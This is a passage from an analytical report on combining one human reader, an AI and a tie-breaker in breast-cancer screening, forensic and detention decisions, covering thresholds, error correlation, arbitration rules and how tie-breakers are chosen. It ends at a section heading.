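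Suppose each human has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and all errors are independent. At a threshold of 0 the tree catches 96% of true positives but clears only 64% of true negatives. At a threshold of 1 those figures swap. In between, the algebra behind the accuracy formula gives

$$\text{sensitivity} = 0.64 + 0.32\,s, \qquad \text{specificity} = 0.64 + 0.32\,c,$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the AI's own sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. Lowering the threshold raises $s$ and reduces $c$. It also changes the workload, because a threshold of 0 sends the tie-breaker everyone whom the first human cleared. In breast screening, that is nearly everyone.

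A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, shows the trade-off between sensitivity and recall rate with one AI at two thresholds. At the lower threshold, the AI matched the first reader's sensitivity of 63.7% but would have recalled 4.0% of women, compared with the reader's 2.7%. At the higher threshold, it would also have recalled 2.7%, but its sensitivity fell to 58.6%.

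### Who chooses the threshold

Data can show what each threshold would do, but somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If the AI's scores are true probabilities and a missed positive is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for an AI acting alone is $1/(1+k)$. A screening service that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall should use about 5%. A court that considers one needless detention as bad as ten mistaken releases should use about 91%. In the tree, the AI's vote matters only when the two humans would disagree. If errors are independent and the humans are equally good at positives and negatives, their opposing answers cancel out, so the same thresholds are right.

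In breast screening, the AI's vendor and local clinicians usually share the choice of which cases reach a second human. GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland, used an AI whose vendor offers six preset thresholds. The study used four of these, tuned on earlier scans from the same site (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The vendor recommended recalibrating before the study began, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals to do so.

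Staffing also affects the choice of threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set a threshold for Google's AI at each site. In two London services, they aimed to have it recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader and to keep arbitration below 2.5 times its usual level. A service with more arbiters could accept a lower threshold and find more cancers.

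The first thresholds, based on scans from around 2016, were far too low. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the first readers' were both 4.7%. The second service was still well over the limit. No patient was affected, because the AI ran silently, but in routine use someone would need authority to change the threshold quickly.

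For detention, a legislature or court should openly set the threshold for labelling someone a future offender, rather than leave it to a software company, because it affects how many people lose their liberty by mistake. For their rearrest data, Berger and colleagues used the threshold that maximised accuracy, which treats wrongly labelling someone a future offender as no worse than missing one. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a court shouldn't adopt it by default. Officials may feel pressure to set the threshold too low, because the public hears about released people who offend but nobody can identify the detained people who wouldn't have offended.

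### How correlation hides errors

No threshold removes agreed errors, and they are more common when human and AI errors are correlated. In the running example, the human is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 15%. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer in 3% of cases and disagree in 29%.

Now let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, counting each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. With error rates $e_H$ and $e_M$,

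$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}.$$

The square root is about 0.143 here, so with a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both are wrong is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.143$, or 7.3%. The human and the AI disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate, $e_H + e_M - 2P(\text{both wrong})$, falls to 20.4%.

| Error correlation | Agreed errors (% of all cases) | Sent to tie-breaker (% of all cases) | Share of agreed decisions that are wrong |
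|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 13.1% |

The human and the AI are exactly as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one. The procedure looks smoother and costs less, but more than one in eight of its undisputed decisions is wrong. A manager who is reassured by the high agreement is making the mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect, which means treating two overlapping sources as independent.

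The tie-breaker may also make the same mistakes as the first human. Berger and colleagues model this by assuming that the AI and the tie-breaker each match the first human's answer on some fraction of cases and otherwise answer independently. In their model, if both correlations with the first human are 0.3, the tree's accuracy in the running example falls from 0.912 to about 0.860. If the correlation between the two humans is 0.5, accuracy falls to about 0.843, which is worse than the AI alone.

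For real data, Berger and colleagues measured correlation with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies. In five of the six datasets, humans were more correlated with each other than with the AI. The median difference in kappa ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.704 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. This helps explain why replacing the second person in a majority vote with an AI improved accuracy. The exception was criminal rearrest, where humans were slightly more correlated with the AI than with each other, by 0.034. That model used only age and prior offences, and people reading a short description of a defendant may well rely on the same two facts.

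Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues report that the AI was wrong in 23% of cases and that the first human disputed the wrong answer in 13% of all cases. That leaves roughly 10% of cases in which the human agreed with the AI's error, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent. So roughly 15% of the decisions on which the human and the AI agreed were wrong.

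A second AI would probably be a worse partner than a human because its errors would overlap more with the first AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and language models on AI safety questions and found an error correlation of 0.41 between human groups and a model, but 0.60 between two models.

Even when human and AI errors have a low average correlation, there can be a group of cases that almost everyone gets wrong. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 laypeople and four AI models to spot fake photographs like those submitted in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. They describe the human and AI errors as largely uncorrelated. But on images from the most convincing generator, people spotted 48.5% of the fakes and the models an average of 5.9%. Even if their misses on these images were independent,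 a human and an AI would both accept about 48% of the fakes as real, so those images would not reach a tie-breaker. Newer systems have replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but image generators have also improved.

Breast screening has a similar problem with cancers that are hard to see. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had a cancer diagnosis. Screening had found 876 of these cancers, and the AI flagged about a quarter of the other 1,125. Neither the human readers nor the AI would have recalled the remaining women, roughly 840, who were 0.7% of all the women but had 42% of the cancers. Many of these cancers were probably invisible or not yet there at the time of the scan, so better reading could not have caught them all.

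### Which agreements to accept

GEMINI shows how much the rule for settling a case matters. Two human readers assessed each woman's case as usual, a third settled disagreements, and none of them saw the AI's output. If the AI recommended a recall but the humans had decided against it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. The researchers then used the recorded answers to simulate other arrangements, and compared 17 in total.

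Some accepted any agreement between the first reader and the AI. If those two disagreed, a second human read the scan, and a third settled any dispute between the humans. The hybrid confirmation tree is similar, but it makes the second human's decision final. Others accepted agreement only on negatives, so every scan that the first reader or the AI flagged as suspicious still went to a second human. The table gives changes relative to ordinary double reading, from the study and the supplement to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Threshold 1 is the strictest of the four, and threshold 4 flags the most women.

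| Rule | Threshold | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any agreement | 1 | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| Accept only agreed negatives | 3 | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Keep both readers and review extra AI positives | 2 | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Accept only agreed negatives and review extra AI positives | 3, then 2 | +10.4% | −0.8% | up to −31% |

The supplement also compares the two rules at the same threshold, 2. Accepting any agreement raised recalls by 1.4%, while accepting only agreed negatives cut them by 14.8%. Under the stricter rule, a second human can reject a recall that the first reader and the AI both recommended. The number of cancers found differed by only about two, from 0.9% above the routine figure under the looser rule to 0.9% below it under the stricter one, which is too small a difference to favour either.

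The extra reviews found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Senior readers looked at 1,345 more scans, most for 30 seconds or less, and recalled 55 women. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, so more human review alone had not been enough to find them. The combined rule in the last row saves enough second readings to offset these reviews.

GEMINI's main weakness is that it doesn't yet have three years of follow-up. A cancer that the first reader, the second reader and the AI all missed doesn't appear in these results, so they can't show how many errors each rule would leave in cases where the readings agree. The study also covered only one AI in one region, and the simulations assume that people would read scans the same way under a different rule.

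In the data from Kelly and colleagues, two of the five services already sent every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers agreed. They arbitrated 12.1% and 5.6% of cases, compared with 2.7% to 3.9% at the three services that arbitrated only disagreements. Replacing the second reader with AI would have cut ordinary human readings by 46% across the five services and raised arbitration readings by 60%, but total reading time would still have fallen by about 32%. Reviewing all proposed recalls also has a medical drawback. In the NHS study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, arbitration overruled some of the AI's correct recalls as well as its wrong ones.

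At the other extreme, a service can recall a woman if either the first reader or the AI flags her. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies of different arrangements of readers and AI. In a German simulation of this rule, the recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5% with no more cancers found. The 25.5% is an upper limit, because the simulation left out the usual consensus meeting.

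In screening, accepting agreed negatives makes sense because there are so many of them, even though it leaves missed cancers unreviewed. In detention decisions, reviewing agreed positives should take priority, because under the basic tree a defendant whom one person and the AI both call high-risk could lose their liberty without a second person looking at the case. Reviewing every positive doesn't fix this under majority voting, because the first human and the AI already have two of the three votes. The rule also has to let the reviewer block the detention or call in a third person.

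A court or clinic could also send a random share of agreed cases to a second human, mainly to estimate for auditing how many agreed errors there are. This is a poor way to correct errors. With an error correlation of 0.3 in the running example, reviewing 5% of agreed cases adds about four reviews per 100 cases and reaches only one agreed error in 20.

Choosing cases where the first human was unsure may catch more errors. In the study by Tan and colleagues, answers given with the maximum confidence rating were right 82% of the time, compared with about 30% for those with the second-lowest rating. Slow answers were also less accurate than fast ones. If this holds for professionals, software could record the first human's confidence and send cases to a second human when the first agreed with the AI but was unsure.

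### Skipping the first human when the AI is confident

All of these rules have a human look at every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that this can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI gives a probability $x$ that a statement is true, and its probabilities are accurate. The AI alone is then right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person who has seen $x$ classifies the statement correctly. If $V(x) < \max(x, 1-x)$, involving the person reduces accuracy, so it is better to let the AI decide.

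In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave too much weight to their own opinions and overrode good predictions when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing, and neither did combining their own probability estimates with the AI's. These results directly challenge the hybrid confirmation tree, because they suggest that a human's independent answer is worth collecting only when the AI is unsure.

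The argument depends on the AI's confidence being reliable, but the models that Tan and colleagues tested all tended to be less accurate when they reported higher confidence. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an organisation can correct misleading probabilities if it has enough cases with known outcomes. A screening programme can collect these cases, though it may take years, but a forensic laboratory often can't.

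Fact-checking errors also matter much less than missed cancers, and the experiment counted both kinds of error equally. Breast-screening studies have tested forms of automation, with mixed results. Sossavi and colleagues report that workflows in which the AI sorted scans by risk found about as many cancers as ordinary reading, with 11% fewer recalls. But in one of these studies, a Swedish simulation in which the AI cleared about half of all scans without a human reader, detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women.

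A more cautious version has a human review every case and uses the AI's risk score to decide which cases also go to a second human. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, describes a French study in which the AI classed 76.6% of scans as low-risk. The researchers estimated that skipping the second reading for this group would remove about 77% of second readings, with a small risk of missing cancers.

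Letting a confident AI decide alone also removes the tree's guarantee that at least one human reached the same answer. That would be especially hard to justify for a decision to detain someone.

### Cases the AI can't read

Sometimes the AI gives no answer to compare with the human reader's. The AI in GEMINI rejected 1,260 scans, about 10% of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. Google's system excludes women with breast implants and scans with missing or additional views, among others. Kelly and colleagues kept two human readers for these cases in their workload estimates, so a clinic that adopts AI still needs enough staff to double-read them.

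The software must never treat a missing AI result as a negative. If it did, a first reader's "no recall" would appear to have the AI's agreement, and nobody else would check the scan. In a hybrid confirmation tree, the safe default is to send every case without an AI result to a second human, with a third available if the two disagree.

Excluded cases also reduce the benefits. Images from another 4,992 women in GEMINI never reached the AI because old software ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The results cover only about 63% of otherwise eligible women. If the rest had kept two human readers, the maximum saving of 31% would have been closer to 20% across the whole group. Fixing the software would recover most of that difference, but scans the AI rejects would still need two people.

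## How the tie-breaker is chosen

When the first human and the AI disagree, the tie-breaker's answer becomes the final decision. A good tie-breaker is skilled at the task, makes different mistakes from the first human, has the authority to decide, is available in time and gains nothing from either answer. These requirements often conflict. For example, the most skilled person in a department tends to have the least time, and may well have trained the first human, in which case the two may make the same mistakes.

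### Skill and position

Suppose a clinic has an expert who is right 90% of the time and a colleague who is right 80% of the time, and its AI is right 85% of the time. Let $a$ be the first human's accuracy and $b$ the tie-breaker's. If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$ab + a\,p_M + b\,p_M - 2ab\,p_M.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the result, so the tree reaches 0.941 whether the expert is the first human or the tie-breaker. As first human, the expert reads every case and the colleague breaks ties in 22% of them. As tie-breaker, the expert reads only 29% of cases. Making the expert the tie-breaker takes slightly more readings in total (1.29 per case instead of 1.22), but it is cheaper if an expert's reading costs at least 10% more than a colleague's.

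When the colleague is the first human, the tie-breaker decides 29% of cases, so each extra percentage point of tie-breaker accuracy adds 0.29 points to the tree's accuracy. A tie-breaker who is right less than about 59% of the time makes the tree less accurate than the AI alone.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues used real data to examine how much skill matters. They took the five datasets in which the same people had judged cases both with and without AI advice, and divided the people in each dataset into three equal groups by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving AI advice to the first human.

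| First human | Low-performing tie-breaker | Middle tie-breaker | High-performing tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

With a low-performing tie-breaker, the tree did worse than AI advice for all three groups of first humans. These losses were smaller than the gains from a high-performing tie-breaker, but a clinic that assigns whoever is free as tie-breaker could lose the tree's advantage over AI advice.

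The gaps between the columns probably overstate what a clinic would gain by making its apparent best performers tie-breakers, because the researchers sorted people by the same unaided answers that they used as tie-breaking votes. Some people had also judged very few cases, an average of ten videos each in the deepfake dataset. If everyone in that dataset had a true accuracy of 70%, the top third would still average about 85% and the bottom third about 54% by chance. A clinic needs a longer record than that, and even with 100 scored cases each, the 10-point gap between the expert and the colleague would be only about twice its standard error.

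### The case for a senior tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues suggest using expensive, high-performing people, such as senior doctors, as tie-breakers, who would then see only the disputed cases. The arithmetic supports this, but only on the assumption that the expert is as accurate on disputed cases as on others.

Disputed cases are usually harder than others. The pooled figures in *Beyond AI advice* imply that people were right in about 69% of all cases, but tie-breakers were right in only about 62% of disputed ones. Tie-breakers backed the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was also right in about 62% of disputes, so on average the tie-breakers did no better than someone who always sided with it.

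Breast screening shows signs of this too. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening appointments. Both found higher rates among women cleared by a consensus meeting than among women cleared by both readers from the start. If the expert's accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on disputed cases, the tree's accuracy would fall from 0.941 to about 0.898. This possible drop makes the promised gain less certain. It is still a reason to choose a skilled tie-breaker, because a weaker one would probably do even worse.

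Shared training is a more serious objection, because a consultant who taught the first human may have passed on the same blind spots. If the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.35, the expert with an accuracy of 0.90 is no more useful than a tie-breaker with an accuracy of 0.80 whose errors are independent. When two candidates are similarly skilled, a clinic should therefore prefer the one who trained or works elsewhere. It should compare them on cases with known outcomes, because a candidate who often disagrees with the first human may simply be making more mistakes.

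If the senior person goes first, a junior tie-breaker may not want to overrule them. If the junior always deferred, the tree would be only as accurate as the senior alone, at 0.90 instead of 0.941. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found evidence that second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some recalls, so those cases never went to arbitration. The study did not examine rank, but a junior who knows that the head of department decided first probably feels more pressure to agree. Hiding the first person's identity and answer from the tie-breaker should help.

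Relying on senior staff to break ties can also cause delays. The San Diego Police Department's *Latent Print Unit Manual* (2025) lists one supervisor, one technical lead and ten other examiners. Suppose a unit like this adopted the tree, and the ten examiners made all the first judgements and disagreed with the AI in 29% of cases. If the supervisor and technical lead broke every tie, each would handle about 45% more cases than an examiner, on top of running the unit. Delay matters less for a screening mammogram than for a suspect in custody. In a colonoscopy, the tie-breaker would have to answer during the procedure.

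### Freedom from a stake

A tie-breaker should gain nothing from either answer. A doctor whose clinic earns money from every follow-up test has an obvious conflict of interest, as does a manager who bought the AI and wants it to look good. Workload can also create a conflict, since a radiologist who runs the follow-up clinic has a reason to recall fewer women when the clinic is full.

But running assessment clinics can also make someone a better judge of whom to recall. Khan, Smith and Wason (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, describe a screening service in Bradford where one group of readers consistently recalled fewer than 5% of women and another group recalled more. The low-recall group ran the assessment clinics, and Khan and colleagues thought that regular feedback explained the difference. A wish to avoid extra work might also have contributed. Banning clinic leaders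 from breaking ties would exclude people who regularly find out whether their recalls were right. It seems better to let them break ties and to check whether their recall rate changes with their clinic's waiting list.

In forensic work, the pressure often comes from detectives who have already arrested someone and want a match. A laboratory manager may also want a quick answer. The tie-breaker should not report to the investigating team or have worked on the case before.

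### One arbiter or a panel

UK breast-screening services settle disagreements in different ways, so they are a good source of evidence on single arbiters and panels. In Coventry, a third reader decided alone. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reported 5,635 arbitrations there over two screening rounds. The service recalled 27% of the women involved, and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer.

A unit in Northern Ireland used consensus meetings instead. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, found that the panel recalled 38% of 815 women, and that 40 of those recalled (12.8%) had cancer. The panel recalled a larger share of women, and more of those women had cancer.

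This doesn't show that panels are better, because the two services worked in different decades with different equipment, and their readers may have disagreed about different kinds of cases. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues report in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* that a weekly meeting at a Bath unit for women with symptoms recalled 54% of the patients it discussed, and 24% of those had cancer. But that meeting also reviewed recalls on which both readers had agreed. A fair comparison would send the same disputed cases to a single arbiter and to a panel, then follow the women whom each cleared.

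The closest thing to such a test is *Arbitration of round masses* (Wharton, Taylor and Cooke, 2013), which compared panels at the Jarvis Centre in Guildford. The centre used a regular pair of experienced readers for each weekday's arbitration. Six of these pairs read the same 36 anonymised cases from the centre's arbitration list. The share of women they recalled ranged from 39% to 81%, and all six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases. They differed in what they saw on the images and in how much weight they gave to factors such as the woman's age.

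The audit covered one type of finding at one centre, and without cancer outcomes it can't show which pair judged best. But although every pair included someone with more than ten years' experience, neither seniority nor a second opinion had produced a common standard, and some women's results apparently depended on the day of the week.

In theory, a panel can substitute for an expert. If three colleagues with an accuracy of 0.80 vote independently on each disputed case, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the tree reaches an accuracy of 0.940, almost the same as with the 0.90 expert. This takes about 1.67 human judgements per case instead of 1.29, even if the third colleague votes only when the first two differ. The benefit shrinks if everyone waits for the most senior person to speak, so each member should record an answer before the discussion starts.

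A single arbiter makes sense for most screening disputes, where a wrong recall usually leads to some anxiety and another test. A panel is easier to justify when a positive decision could send someone to prison or to major surgery. The EDITH trial won't show which is more accurate. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), allows either a third expert or a panel to arbitrate, and the trial randomises clinic days between ways of using AI, not between kinds of arbitration. It will measure how often cases go to arbitration and how much work that creates.

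### Rotas and random draws

A fixed senior arbiter is consistent, but that person's mistakes and leniency affect every disputed case. A rota spreads the work and is simple to run. But everyone knows who is on duty, so a first human who wants a particular outcome can wait for a tie-breaker who is likely to favour it.

A random draw from a qualified pool removes that opportunity, but it lowers accuracy by a predictable amount compared with always using the best people. If errors are independent, the tree's accuracy rises linearly with the tie-breaker's accuracy, so a random draw performs like the pool's average member. If half the pool is right 90% of the time and half 80%, the tree is right about 92.7% of the time, 1.5 percentage points less than with the best people alone. A department can recover some of this accuracy by raising the entry standard, but those who remain in the pool will have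 more work.

Random selection doesn't make tie-breakers consistent with one another. If the Jarvis pairs had been drawn at random, a woman's result would still have depended on which pair she got. A service could give all its tie-breakers the same set of old cases every few months, as the Jarvis audit did, and discuss any large differences in their decisions. Cases with known outcomes would be best, because otherwise the group might settle on a shared standard that is wrong.

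Hackney and colleagues, also at the 2021 conference, surveyed 49 screening units and interviewed 21 professionals. They recommended using performance data to choose arbiters, hiding the original reader's identity and considering a central arbitration service. Each arbiter in a central service would see enough cases for their performance to be measured, and it would be easier to find one who didn't train with the first human. The survey and interviews don't show how many errors a central service would prevent.

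### Letting an algorithm assign the case

Some people are better at certain kinds of cases, which neither a rota nor a random draw takes into account. Research on "learning to defer" studies how software can learn when to pass a case to a human, and some of it also considers which human to choose. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best policy under workload limits has a simple form. Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the chance that person $i$ gets a case with features $x$ right, and let $\lambda_i$ be a price on that person's time. The case should go to whoever has the highest

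$$\mu_i(x) - \lambda_i.$$

The algorithm has to estimate these values as it runs. It updates its estimate of a person's ability after each outcome, and raises the penalty for choosing them when they get more than their share of cases.

The result suggests sending senior staff the disputes where they would improve most on a colleague's accuracy, rather than the hardest ones. Suppose the expert would be right about 55% of blurred scans and the colleague 54%, but the expert would be right about 85% of unusual masses and the colleague 65%. The blurred scans are harder, but the expert's limited time would prevent far more errors if spent on the masses.

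Wu and colleagues found that this kind of assignment consistently beat random assignment in their experiments. However, AI models stood in for most of the people, and the main tests used only two at a time. The algorithm also received the correct answer immediately, which rarely happens in screening or forensic work.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can learn from past cases that only one expert judged, and that accepts new workload limits when staff are away. It estimates each expert's chance of error, then searches for the set of case assignments with the lowest expected cost, weighting false alarms and misses differently. In simulated fraud detection, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. All nine fraud analysts were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how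 well the system would work with a team of radiologists.

If reliable outcomes are slow to arrive, an organisation may be tempted to count a tie-breaker as right when they agree with the AI. The assignment algorithm would then learn to send disputes to the people most likely to side with the AI, and the tree would gradually lose its protection against AI errors. A hospital that uses such an algorithm should train it only on real outcomes and keep sending some disputes to randomly chosen tie-breakers, so that it continues to learn about all of them.

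### Could another AI break ties?

A second AI would be a cheap tie-breaker and always available. If it were right 85% of the time, like the first AI, and its errors were independent, the final decision would be right about 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a human tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time. Each case would also need only one human. But if the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.60, like those of the language models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accuracy would fall to about 88.1%.

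Human tie-breakers also make some of the same errors as the first human. If the two people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, the ordinary tree's accuracy would be about 0.878, so accuracy alone doesn't rule out an AI tie-breaker.

The bigger loss is that decisions would no longer need a human's approval, because two AI systems could outvote the only human involved. In the running example, this would happen in about 16% of cases if the systems' errors were independent and in 24% if their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A doctor might have to recall a patient when no human thought it necessary, or a court might detain someone whom the only human assessor had called low-risk.

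A second AI could reduce the workload without that power. The first human's answer would stand if the second AI agreed with it, and a second human would decide if the second AI agreed with the first AI instead. A human would then have approved every outcome, as in the original tree. In the running example, the tree's accuracy stays at 0.912 if the two humans are equally accurate, the two AI systems are equally accurate, and the AI errors are independent of the human errors. The share of cases that need a second human falls from 29% to between 16% and 24%, depending on how much the two systems' errors overlap. This version is somewhat less accurate than the original tree when the second human is more skilled than the first, and nobody seems to have tested it on real cases.

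### What forensic laboratories do

Two trained forensic examiners can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so laboratories need rules for resolving disputes. In the United States, an organisation called OSAC drafts standards for forensic work. Its *Best Practice Recommendations for the Resolution of Conflicts in Toolmark Value Determinations* (2026) covers marks left by tools and firearms. The two examiners first discuss their disagreement. If they can't resolve it, the case goes to laboratory management, which can appoint a third examiner or a panel. The third examiner works without knowing the earlier conclusions and records an answer before talking to either colleague. Where practicable, neither of the original examiners should choose the third.

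Under these rules, management considers all three conclusions and decides how to proceed, so the third examiner's conclusion isn't final. A laboratory that wanted to use the hybrid confirmation tree would have to give up that discretion, because a manager who can overrule the tie-breaker makes the final decision instead.

The fingerprint rules are closer to the tree. Under OSAC's draft *Best Practice Recommendation for the Resolution of Conflicts in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), the laboratory checks whether the blind third examiner agrees with either of the first two. If so, the examiner with whom the third agrees keeps or takes over the case. The alternatives are a majority decision by a panel or an examination by an outside agency. The published 2022 standard kept these main options, according to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Best Practice Recommendation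 142*.

Under both sets of OSAC rules, no examiner can be forced to report a conclusion they don't believe. If an examiner disagrees with an AI and the tie-breaker sides with the AI, the examiner can refuse to sign the report, and the AI can't sign it or explain it in court. So the tie-breaker has to be qualified and willing to take over the case, which rules out an anonymous outside reader who sends back only a yes or no.

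The draft rules also give fingerprint examiners five possible answers, from exclusion to identification, with "inconclusive" in the middle, so three people can give three different answers. If nobody can resolve the conflict, the laboratory has to report that there was no consensus. A laboratory that used the tree would need to decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive answer from the tie-breaker. Counting it as no match is safer when the question is whether to link someone to a crime.

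The FBI has taken a more hierarchical approach. According to a presentation on FBI Laboratory policy, disputes go up the management chain to a review board and then to the laboratory's director, until the examiners agree or the director decides. The presentation reports that two disputes had reached the director, both from the fingerprint units. This process gives a clear final decision, but the director may not be good at comparing fingerprints, and an examiner may give in to a senior manager before the dispute gets that far.

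Small laboratories can run out of people who know nothing about a case. AAFS gave this reason when, in reply to a comment on the draft fingerprint standard, it rejected a proposal to let examiners bring in a third colleague themselves, warning that early consultation "risks 'using up' an eligible" third examiner. The tree helps slightly, because the AI replaces one of the people in the dispute. But the first human still needs to leave at least one possible tie-breaker out of discussions of a difficult case.

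A laboratory may follow only part of a written standard. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records one laboratory that had adopted only part of the fingerprint standard. The laboratory hadn't yet reviewed some clauses and was still writing its procedure for blind verification.

### Who appoints the tie-breaker

Deciding who can serve as a tie-breaker should be separate from choosing one for a particular case. A clinical director or a laboratory's quality manager can approve a pool of people using published criteria. Software can then draw a name from the pool, excluding the first human and anyone with a connection to the case. In criminal cases, the law may reserve the final decision for a judge, in which case this method can only choose who gives the second assessment.

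The choice of tie-breaker can matter a great deal. Suppose a court service assesses 100 defendants and has 29 disputes, and its reviewers vary as much as the Jarvis pairs did. The strictest reviewer would label about 23 of the 29 high-risk, and the most lenient about 11. Whoever chooses between those two reviewers could therefore change the outcome for about 12 people with the same case files.

The software should draw the tie-breaker's name only after it has locked the first human's and the AI's answers. If the first human knew the name earlier, they could change their answer to avoid a dispute or delay the case until someone else was available. The person drawn should be able to withdraw because of illness or a conflict of interest, but they must give a reason, and the software should then make another random draw. Without that rule, a manager could keep declaring people unavailable until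 a convenient name came up. Neither the AI's vendor nor the police officers on the case should have access to the draw.

Choosing tie-breakers at random doesn't prevent bias if someone can control who is in the pool. A screening service under pressure to reduce recalls could appoint only readers who recall few patients, and a prosecutor's office could favour experts who usually find a match. The outcomes would then lean one way even if each draw were fair. Someone outside the organisation should therefore approve changes to the pool, after seeing how the chosen and rejected candidates judged the same set of cases with known answers.

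## What the tie-breaker sees and how disagreements are resolved

A tie-breaker can work blind or informed. A blind tie-breaker sees only the raw case that the first human received. An informed tie-breaker also sees the two earlier answers and knows which one came from the AI. The accuracy formula for the hybrid confirmation tree assumes a blind tie-breaker, because it gives the tie-breaker the same chance of being right whatever the AI answered. In clinical practice, tie-breakers are often informed. For example, NHS breast-screening arbiters can normally read what both readers decided and see where they marked the image.

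An informed tie-breaker is in a similar position to someone who receives AI advice, so the AI-as-advisor formula applies to them too. The formula then uses the chance $u$ that the tie-breaker backs the AI when it is right (in place of $h$) and the chance $v$ that they reject its answer when it is wrong (in place of $1-f$).

In the running example, with humans right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, a blind tie-breaker has $u = v = 0.8$ and the tree reaches an accuracy of 0.912. A tie-breaker who distrusts the AI might reject 90% of its wrong answers but back only 60% of its correct ones, which gives 0.890. One who defers to the AI might back 90% of its correct answers but reject only 60% of its wrong ones, which gives 0.905. Seeing the earlier answers helps only if it makes the tie-breaker better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

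### How well blind tie-breakers do

The tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* were blind. Their accuracy of about 62% on disputed cases combines 71% when the AI was right with 47% when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues found that the first human disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of all cases and with a wrong AI in 13%, so the average is

$$\frac{21 \times 0.71 + 13 \times 0.47}{21 + 13} \approx 0.62.$$

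By the same calculation, people who received the AI's answer as advice and disagreed with it were only 52% accurate. They resisted wrong answers more often than the tie-breakers did, but mostly by keeping their own answer, and the AI was right more often than they were.

The final answer was right about 68% of the time when tie-breakers sided with the AI, but only about 50% of the time when they sided with the first human. This is probably because the two people often made the same mistake. These figures are averages over very different tasks, most of them done by laypeople, and a good specialist might do better.

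In principle, a tie-breaker who knew about the dispute could use this. Let $r$ be the share of disputes in which the AI is right, and $q$ the probability that the tie-breaker gives to the AI's answer after looking at the case alone, starting from even odds. If what the tie-breaker sees is independent of the earlier answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{AI right}) = \frac{rq}{rq + (1-r)(1-q)}.$$

This is above one half whenever $q > 1-r$. With $r$ at 62%, the tie-breaker should side with the AI unless they are more than 62% confident that it is wrong. The earlier answers should therefore change the tie-breaker's decision only when they are fairly unsure.

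### How earlier opinions influence people

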